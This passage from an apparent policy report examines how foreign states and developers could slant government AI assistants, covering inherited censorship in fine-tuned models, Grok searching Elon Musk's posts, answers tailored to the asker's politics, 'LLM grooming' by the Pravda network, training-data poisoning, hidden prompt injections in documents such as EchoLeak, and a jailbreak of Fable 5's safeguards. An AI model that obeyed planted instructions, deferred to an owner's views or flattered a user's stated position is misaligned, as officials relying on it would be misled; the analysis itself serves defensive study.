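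Both developers openly named the base model they used, so an official could find out. But most officials would see only the national model's name and assume that someone local had decided how it discusses foreign policy.

South Korea publicly debated how much foreign technology a national base model could contain. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* describes how the government promised computing power and staff to five groups of companies competing to build one. Around New Year 2026, critics examined the entries and found foreign components. Naver Cloud admitted that its model used a Qwen component that turns images into numbers, and defended this as ordinary engineering. The science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud in January for failing the independence requirement. Another competitor, Upstage, was accused of deriving its model from one by Zhipu, the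 Chinese company now called Z.ai. Upstage denied this and showed its training records at a public session.

The Korean dispute was about originality, which is only loosely connected with slant. An image component from Qwen can hardly carry a view on Taiwan into a text answer, but a model trained from scratch on other models' answers could pick up quite a lot of their slant. Ozerov's ranking placed Upstage's Solar Pro 4 among the Chinese models. This does not prove copying, because Solar Pro 4 is a different model from the contest entry, and companies that train on similar texts may end up with models that express similar views.

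### What happens to the slant after fine-tuning

*Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether a derivative model keeps the slant of the model it was built on. By the end of July 2025, Ito and Takaguchi had found 19 Japanese models built on Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four of the Qwen-based ones and compared them with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama. Their 300 questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to help developers comply with China's content rules. A program searched the answers for phrases that signalled a refusal or a reservation.

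| Models | Refusals and reservations |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese | 40.7% |
| 4 Japanese, built on Qwen | 11.7% |
| 4 Western (Llama) | 5.8% |

On average, a Japanese derivative avoided about 35 of the 300 questions, compared with 122 for a Chinese model and 17 for Llama. Retraining for the Japanese market apparently removed most of the avoidance, though nothing suggests the companies intended this. Some derivatives still showed clear traces of avoidance.

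These figures measure caution more than slant. A fluent answer that repeated Beijing's position would have counted as normal, and a phrase such as "as an AI language model" counted as a reservation even though Western models use it too. The researchers also asked for answers in Chinese and cut them off at 100 tokens, or a few sentences. A Japanese official would write in Japanese and read the whole answer, so the rate in her work could be higher or lower.

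Other results are consistent with this. Willison (2024) relayed one person's early, informal tests, in which some fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2 seemed free of significant Chinese censorship. Ozerov tested newer derivatives and found that some endorsed official Chinese positions less often than the original Qwen, though the original's slant could still emerge. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 retrained to answer questions on which the original was censored. The name refers to the year of American independence, so a buyer in a third country might wonder whether the model was neutral or had an American slant.

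Developers can also use a foreign model through distillation, which means training a new "student" model on its answers without copying its weights. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The original model's answer denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student's answer affirmed it. CTGT built the student for financial reasoning, so its training data may have included few of the original's political answers. CTGT also has some commercial interest in showing that inherited censorship is manageable because it sells distilled models, although it says those it ships to customers do not use Chinese models.

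A derived model can have much less political slant than its base model, but developers cannot count on this, and nobody has shown that the remaining slant is harmless. A government should test its finished national model rather than rely on results for the base. It should test again whenever the base changes, because two versions of SEA-LION built on different base models could answer questions about Taiwan differently while looking the same to users.

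### Grok and Elon Musk

The clearest case of a commercial model deferring to one actor is Grok, which looked up the views of Elon Musk, an American businessman. In July 2025, within days of Grok 4's release, users who asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians saw it searching for Musk's posts on the subject. Some of its answers then referred to his view. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* appears to use this case as its real example, without naming the model.

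The published system prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, then looked for the company's or Musk's position in order to match it. The company changed the system prompt to stop this. Its explanation is plausible, but xAI also had the most to lose from a different one.

Two months earlier, Grok had begun bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Someone who saw only the answers could not have distinguished this behaviour, which came from an instruction a person had typed, from the later behaviour, which apparently arose without one.

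Users discovered the searches for Musk's posts because Grok displayed them. A model that had picked up his opinions in training could have reproduced them without searching, and a ministry's interface might hide the search steps. In September 2025 the US government agreed to offer Grok to its agencies. An official there who asked about regulating electric cars would have had reason to wonder whether the answer reflected the views of Musk, who also runs Tesla.

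### Slant that follows the reader

A model may also slant its answers towards the politics of whoever is asking. In one AlgorithmWatch test, the model answered emails about AI regulation from the offices of the Social Democrat Saskia Esken and the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz. It told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's office that it favoured caution, with medium confidence both times.

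The emails differed in the positions they stated as well as in the politician they named. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, and Merz's that it worried about the burden on companies. The model may have responded to these statements rather than to the names, though AlgorithmWatch presents the result as the effect of switching the politician. Either way, two offices could have gone into the same parliamentary hearing with opposite accounts of the evidence from one assistant.

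A second test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's output treated it as implausible that the foundation would argue this way. But a human reader might reasonably take an argument more seriously when it comes from someone who normally rejects it.

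Neither result favours a foreign state, but both make such bias harder to detect. If a tester asks about Chinese equipment while posing as a worried security officer, and about Swedish equipment while posing as a buyer in a hurry, the answers may differ only because of the roles. The prompts therefore need to be identical except for the supplier's name.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Random variation is a further problem, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose one model gives answers favourable to a manufacturer 50 per cent of the time and another 55 per cent. A tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap when there is none. The standard formula for the number of answers needed from each model is:

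n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. The tester needs roughly 1,600 answers from each model, or more than 3,000 in all. Smaller gaps require many more answers, with about 9,800 per model needed to tell 50 per cent from 52. With 190 questions, as in CAISI's DeepSeek test, a tester could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points around the 50 per cent mark.

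The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Asking 160 questions ten times each also produces 1,600 answers, but the ten answers to one question will resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 1,600 answers are equivalent to about 290 independent ones (1,600 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5). Writing more questions is usually better than repeating a few.

A tester who makes many comparisons will also find false differences. Comparing two identical models on 40 topics at the 5 per cent significance level should produce about two apparent differences by chance, and a newspaper could easily report only those two.

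Matched pairs are more efficient. A ministry could take 500 tender documents and ask for a recommendation on each, once with a Chinese manufacturer's name and once with a Swedish one's. Suppose the recommendation changes in 50 cases, favouring the Swedish manufacturer in 35 and the Chinese one in 15. If the name made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 150 such tests. With 1,000 answers, the ministry would have found a tilt of four percentage points, but not yet its cause.

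### Why slant does not prove intention

The same slanted answer can result from training data, rules written for the public in the developer's home country, caution about users' safety, or a tendency to agree with the user. Foreign intelligence officers could also have tampered with the model, but no one can tell from the answer alone whether they did.

Some effects of political training make little sense as deliberate choices. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time. When the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject, such as use in Tibet, the likelihood of severe flaws rose by up to 50 per cent. Someone may have wanted Tibetan organisations to have insecure software, but it seems at least as likely that training the model to treat a subject as dangerous disrupted its work on anything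 related to it.

Evidence about a developer's instructions can help an investigator judge intent. China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows Chinese media, asked a Qwen model about China's international reputation and forced its reasoning to begin with a line about recalling what it had learned in fine-tuning. According to CEIAS, the model then produced rules such as "Avoid any negative or critical statements", while its rules for the United States, Kenya and Belgium called for neutrality. The difference suggests that Alibaba, Qwen's developer, may have trained the model to treat China more favorably. But the forced opening line may have led the model to produce rules that were not in its training, so they are weaker evidence than a document from Alibaba would be.

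A slanted answer should raise less suspicion of tampering the more likely an untampered model is to give it. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a foreign service has tampered with a Chinese model. Beijing's line on Taiwan would appear in 95 per cent of tampered models, but also in 90 per cent of untampered ones, because China's content rules require it. Finding that line would raise the chance of tampering from 1 per cent to only 1.05 per cent.

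A consistent preference for one country's railway signalling would be stranger than a political slant. If it appeared in half of tampered models and 2 per cent of untampered ones, finding it would raise the chance of tampering from about 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. The ministry should then investigate, although an innocent cause would still be four times as likely. The published tests concentrate on Taiwan, Xinjiang and human rights, where a Chinese model's slant is easiest to measure but is the weakest evidence of a secret operation.

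## Foreign propaganda and planted instructions in what assistants read

A foreign state can influence an assistant's answers by publishing text where the assistant is likely to find it, or by sending the text to the ministry. It doesn't need to tamper with the model or have any hold over its developer.

### How outside text gets into an answer

Developers gather much of their training text from the open web, so a page published today may affect how a model released next year describes a country. This process is slow, and the publisher cannot know whether a developer will collect the page or filter it out. In the laboratory, however, 250 tainted documents were enough to change a model's behavior in crude ways. Any effect from training lasts as long as the model stays in use. A page can also influence answers within hours if the assistant fetches it when an official asks a question, but that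 effect ends when the page disappears or the operator blocks the site.

A model that a government trains and hosts at home is exposed through both its training data and its web searches. Swiss and American developers draw on much the same web for training, and a web search from a server in Bern returns much the same pages as one from Virginia.

The developers of TildeOpen, a European open model, thought the risk serious enough to filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web pages on those subjects tend to give only one side. A government that adopts the model relies on the developers' judgement about which material to distrust.

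### The Pravda network

The main dispute over whether such influence works is about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of the English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, concluded that the articles were probably aimed at machines, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

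NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, such as that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social in Ukraine. NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 34 per cent of the 450 responses, refuted it in 48 per cent and gave no real answer in 18 per cent. They linked to Pravda articles in 56 responses.

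*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a much smaller effect. The researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each place. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8 per cent), and only four of these used the links to support the claim. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists.

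Pravda links appeared in 12 per cent of the answers in NewsGuard's audit and 8 per cent in Alyukov's. The audits differ much more in how often the chatbots repeated the claims, and the prompts and scoring probably explain much of that gap. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either took the claim for granted or tried to elicit misinformation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a caveat, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. Alyukov's team complains that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, so outsiders cannot check how much each choice mattered. NewsGuard sells data on unreliable sites to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

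### Why obscure questions get worse answers

In Alyukov's results, the rate of links to Pravda depended heavily on the subject of the prompt. Each prompt produced 32 answers. The five prompts adapted from NewsGuard drew 14 links in 160 answers, or about 9 per cent. Five prompts about very specific claims, including stories about biological laboratories in Armenia, drew 20 links in 160 answers, or 12.5 per cent. The three widely debunked claims drew none. The researchers could have reported a rate as low as zero or as high as 12.5 per cent by using only one kind of prompt.

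The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, deliberately choosing subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. It found that each model repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). The results are very informative about data voids, but they are almost no guide to how often an ordinary user would meet such a claim.

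Suppose an assistant repeats planted claims in 70 per cent of its answers on obscure subjects and, to invent a figure, in 1 per cent of the rest. If *s* is the share of questions on obscure subjects, then:

overall rate = *s* × 0.70 + (1 − *s*) × 0.01

The same assistant would have an overall rate of 1.7 per cent if one question in a hundred were obscure, and 35.5 per cent if half were.

Alyukov and colleagues take the concentration of Pravda links in obscure subjects as evidence against grooming, which they would expect to affect all kinds of prompts. But writing about subjects that nobody else covers would be a good strategy for someone who wanted to influence chatbots, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Their results still count against the stronger claim that the Pravda network has distorted chatbots' answers in general.

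There is some evidence that Russian influence campaigns intend to target AI systems. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, telling a conference there that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* relays Bloomberg's reporting on a sanctioned Russian contractor's leaked plans, which included monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. This account is second-hand, and the quotas do not show that the contractor succeeded. Alyukov and colleagues point out that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

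A data void can also close. In an informal check reported by the Australian university UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had originally tested and linked to fact-checks. NewsGuard's publicity may have helped produce the reliable coverage that had been missing.

Few journalists will do the same for a claim about railway signalling. Alyukov and colleagues say people seldom meet Kremlin claims in normal use because they would have to ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics, but officials ask such questions as part of their job. If the official in the transport ministry asks about the security record of one type of signalling equipment, her assistant may find little besides the manufacturer's brochures.

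Small countries have more of these gaps. Volny.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes how an Estonian journalist asked ChatGPT about Aivo Peterson, who faced treason charges in Estonia, and got answers that repeatedly cited TASS, the Russian state news agency. It also reports that the German broadcaster NDR found Pravda cited in answers to only two of 30 queries, so the Pravda network itself may be a minor part of the problem.

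### Other Russian sources

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, looked for a wider range of Russian sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that ISD put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Nearly 18 per cent of the 300 answers cited a source attributed to the Russian state, but only two links came from the Pravda network.

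The wording of the question also mattered. Neutral questions produced such citations 11 per cent of the time, biased ones 18 per cent, and requests for material to support a pro-Russian view 24 per cent. ISD counted sources whether or not the answer agreed with them, and an answer about peace talks could reasonably cite the Russian foreign ministry. More worryingly, ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, reposted on an Azerbaijani website, alongside reliable sources. A filter that blocked only RT's own site would have missed it.

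ISD found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but it did not test Russian. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, included Russian among the languages it tested. It examined 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how assistants retrieve sources, because the rate did not rise before the election. A Latvian official who asks in Russian to understand Russian-speaking voters may therefore see different sources than a colleague who asks in Latvian.

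All these tests used commercial models or public services. NewsGuard's *Reports* lists a 2026 audit in which Le Chat, Mistral's public chatbot, repeated state-sponsored falsehoods about the war in Iran half the time. The French armed forces ministry, which also uses Mistral, said that its tool was completely different and customised. That may well be true, since a tool that cannot search the open web would not fetch the same pages. The audit is therefore weak evidence about both the ministry's tool and Austria's GovGPT.

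### State media in training data

Most training data is secret, so researchers who want to know what models learn from study open collections of web pages made for training them. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two of these collections and found 118 million articles from state media. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets that governments control.

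In English, state media made up only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the pages. Within that share, the proportion from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The rise was steepest from late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of their earlier number, probably because publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages to protect their work from AI companies. Pages from controlled outlets, whose governments are happy to give their articles away, fell far less.

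The United States supplied the most English pages, 15.7 million, ahead of Russia with 8.3 million. More than half of the American pages count as controlled because the database that Li and colleagues used reclassified Voice of America and its sister stations in 2025, and the researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent.

State media supply a larger share of pages in languages with less other text online. They account for 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian pages, mostly from controlled outlets, compared with 1.0 per cent of Russian pages and 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages. The share for one of the two written forms of Norwegian is 7.7 per cent, but all of it comes from independent broadcasting.

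Counting by web address misses copies of articles on other sites. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the Nature paper behind Osmonbekov's article, searched for matching wording instead. It found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in another open collection overlapped heavily with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Only 12 per cent of these overlapping documents came from known government or news sites. That is about 0.2 per cent of all the Chinese documents, close to Li's figure for Chinese, although the collections differ. A filter that blocked only official websites would miss most of the copied text.

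To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an older and fairly small model, on Chinese articles. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar events had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so a large model trained on the same articles among billions of others might change less.

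Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated several of the tests on current models. He reports on his website, solomonmg, that the main findings hold and that newer models complete distinctive phrases from state media more often than older ones did. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional, because the Chinese state wrote the articles for human readers, but they worry that governments will now see a reason to write for models.

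### When an assistant reads both sides

Li and colleagues also tested how retrieved state media affect answers about 251 disputed territories. They had four models, all now old, choose which country each territory belonged to. The models' answers varied more between languages when they read only media from the country whose language the question was in. The effect was strongest with that country's English-language articles, which it publishes mainly for foreigners.

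Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages, but also made them agree less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for who owns a territory, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found it citing Pravda sites. An official who has her assistant read articles from all the claimants may get a more consistent answer, but she cannot assume that it is more accurate.

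### Instructions hidden in documents

Planted instructions, or prompt injections, can work because the model reads the system prompt, the official's question and the documents as one long run of text. Developers train models to follow the operator and the user and to treat documents only as material to work on, but this training sometimes fails. Suppose a lobbying paper contains a sentence telling any AI system to leave the chapter on security out of its summary. A model may leave the chapter out. A human reader would find the sentence suspicious, but the author may have put it where people are unlikely to see it.

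The best-known flaw of this kind in office software is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email that might later cause Copilot to leak internal information, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used it.

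EchoLeak concerned data theft, but it shows that text from a stranger could act as an instruction inside a widely used workplace assistant. It does not show that anyone has used a planted instruction to change an official's advice. Changing a summary would be simpler than stealing data in one respect, because the summary only has to reach the official who asked for it, while stolen data has to leave the organisation, and security staff can watch for that or block it.

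The attacker would also leave evidence, because the planted instruction stays in the email or paper, where an investigator can find it and see who sent it. The instruction is much better evidence of intent than a slanted answer, but it helps only if the ministry keeps the document and somebody has a reason to reread it.

### What would differ in a ministry

The Pravda network publishes millions of articles without knowing who will ask about them, but someone trying to influence a ministry can target its assistant far more precisely. Governments announce their consultations and tenders, often with a deadline and an address for replies, so an outsider knows roughly what an assistant will read and when. A foreign company could send a single document to the office handling a signalling tender. A closed document store offers little protection if officials routinely add incoming papers to it.

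Incoming mail is the easiest way for outsiders to get text to a government assistant, because a ministry has to accept letters from almost anyone. An outsider may not need a hidden instruction to influence the assistant's summary of those letters. If 200 of 300 replies to a consultation make the same point in slightly different words, the assistant could truthfully report that most respondents agree, while an official reading the letters might notice that they sound alike.

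Lobbying papers are openly one-sided, and officials know how to read them as long as they can see who wrote them. A summary can leave that out, so a manufacturer's claim that its equipment meets every security requirement may become a plain statement that it does. Something similar already happens with propaganda. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study in which the British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian outlet. About one answer in six supported the claims, and another 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source.

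Foreign-language press may be the hardest material for officials to check, since they often use an assistant because they cannot read the original. They depend on it to choose the articles as well as translate them. When a state controls most of a country's newspapers, an accurate summary of them will largely repeat the government's views. A foreign ministry needs to know those views, so blocking the sources would make its staff less informed. The staff need the summary to identify the government that controls each newspaper.

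Even a cautious answer can mislead. In Alyukov's test, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without supporting their claims presented the sites as part of "conflicting reports". An official who reads that reports conflict about a security flaw may leave it out of a one-page note, even if one of the reports is made up.

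## Government powers over AI suppliers and their use

A supplier state can go directly to the company that provides an assistant, while someone who plants text on the web has to hope that the assistant finds it. The state could order the company to withdraw the service, hand over what officials have typed, or secretly change the answers. Laws and official acts are good evidence of what a state can do, and occasionally of what it has done, but there is much more public evidence of withdrawals than of secretly changed answers.

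### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Three days later, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Another law firm's account, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

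Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a government assistant built on an older version of Claude could have continued as before.

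The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Both sides were defending their own conduct. Foreign governments that used the models lost access to them, though they had no part in the dispute.

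The US government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to some American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners.

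By then Anthropic had also worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the method Amazon had found. The company admits that the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and an older model answers instead. Anthropic also promised the American government earlier access to its most capable new models and computing power for joint research. Pressure from a supplier state had therefore changed what a model would do for users in every country, and officials in Vienna or Bern had no say in it. Because Anthropic announced the change and it concerned hacking, it is a poor precedent for secretly slanting advice on a railway tender.

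The government sometimes relied on a request instead of an order. It asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

### What allied governments lost

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off. Some companies that had been testing an earlier preview of Mythos kept access to it, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco. The think tank CEPA argues that the order, which was intended to stop hackers, hurt the people who defend against them.

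French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Earlier that month, the European Commission had proposed a law to prevent access to strategically important AI from depending on foreign states' discretion. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicted that Brussels would feel vindicated.

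*The Anthropic episode*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was not a kill switch aimed at Europe, because the models were just as unavailable in the United States as in France. It says the order probably singled out foreigners only because export control was the legal tool available. This is convincing for the first two weeks, but after 26 June some American organisations had Mythos 5 back while foreign partners were still waiting.

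Access was again unequal in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as a first for the institute. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of a Financial Times report by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, reports that some British officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold access, but nobody has confirmed this. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that month, which is evidence against a general American ban. Losing access matters more for the institute than for most users because it is one of the few organisations outside the United States equipped to look for hidden behaviour in the leading models.

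### Export law after the order

The Commerce Department based its letter on a 2018 export control statute and on a regulation meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

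One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, so it took effect before any court could consider whether it was lawful.

In November 2026 the department's export control bureau issued a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) describes it as covering advanced chips and the servers that contain them, and does not mention access to models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also formally rescinds a Biden-era regulation that had put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce that regulation. Even for chips, the bureau's authority over remote access is open to doubt, because it had lobbied for a new statute, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access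 To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A ministry that rents an American model is in much the same position as in June. Washington could send another letter, and the ministry has no published criteria for predicting when.

### The prosecutor's e-mail and the French Senate

American sanctions had disrupted office software at a foreign institution a year earlier. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. American companies generally may not provide services to someone under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

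Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson said that Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. These statements are compatible with the Associated Press report, since the court could keep its service while its prosecutor lost his. It remains unclear from them whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

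On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that the American government would never obtain French citizens' data from Microsoft without France's agreement. Carniaux said that he could not, but that it had never happened. Microsoft examines each demand and contests those it considers unfounded, but must comply with valid ones. Under the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, that obligation covers data that an American provider controls, wherever the provider stores it.

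Carniaux had clear commercial reasons to offer the guarantee, so his refusal is strong evidence of the legal duty. His statement that no transfer had happened is weaker evidence, because American authorities can forbid a company to disclose some demands, and an employee in France might not know about them. Data from an AI assistant could also reveal more than a ministry's finished note about its decision, because officials' questions show what they did not know and which options they were considering.

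### Chinese law on intelligence and on content

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 places a broader duty on companies. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help. On a plain reading, an intelligence officer could ask Alibaba for a customer's data or for a change to a model, and Alibaba would have to keep the request secret.

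Chinese officials reply that the law also protects the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, and that Beijing does not ask companies to break other countries' laws. Some scholars of Chinese law read Article 7 as a general statement of duty rather than a power to order specific acts. This reading is less reassuring because a Chinese company could not realistically fight an intelligence agency in an independent court. Under either reading, the law is not evidence that any agency has asked an AI developer to mislead foreign officials.

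Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or harms the country's image. Under a technical standard published in 2024, developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a second set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, culture and history. Developers therefore have to make the model discuss the political system in terms that the assessors accept, rather than refuse to discuss China.

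These rules exempt services that companies do not offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer could lawfully build a separate model for foreign users. Training and maintaining one model is cheaper, however, and the slant that testers have measured in Chinese models is consistent with developers using one model for both markets.

### American rules on neutrality

The American government sets content requirements for AI models through its purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user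 asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office instructed agencies on how to put these principles into contracts. Under the order, a supplier that breaks the contract terms may have to pay for the removal of its model.

Companies must follow the Chinese rules to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, while the American order applies only to what federal agencies buy. An American company can decline the contract and still sell its model to everyone else. The American order lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results, which should make hiding an instruction riskier. China's standard goes much further in prescribing how a model may discuss particular subjects.

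The American order's neutral wording does not make it neutral in practice. Its main example of an ideology to keep out of models is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", a cause that the president's opponents support, and the administration that wrote the order also judges whether suppliers comply. A company that wants federal contracts might find it simplest to make the same changes to its model for all customers. An official in Bern could then receive answers tuned to satisfy a purchasing office in Washington. Nobody has shown that the order has had this effect, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had changed its model because of the order or for its own reasons.

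### A state against its own supplier

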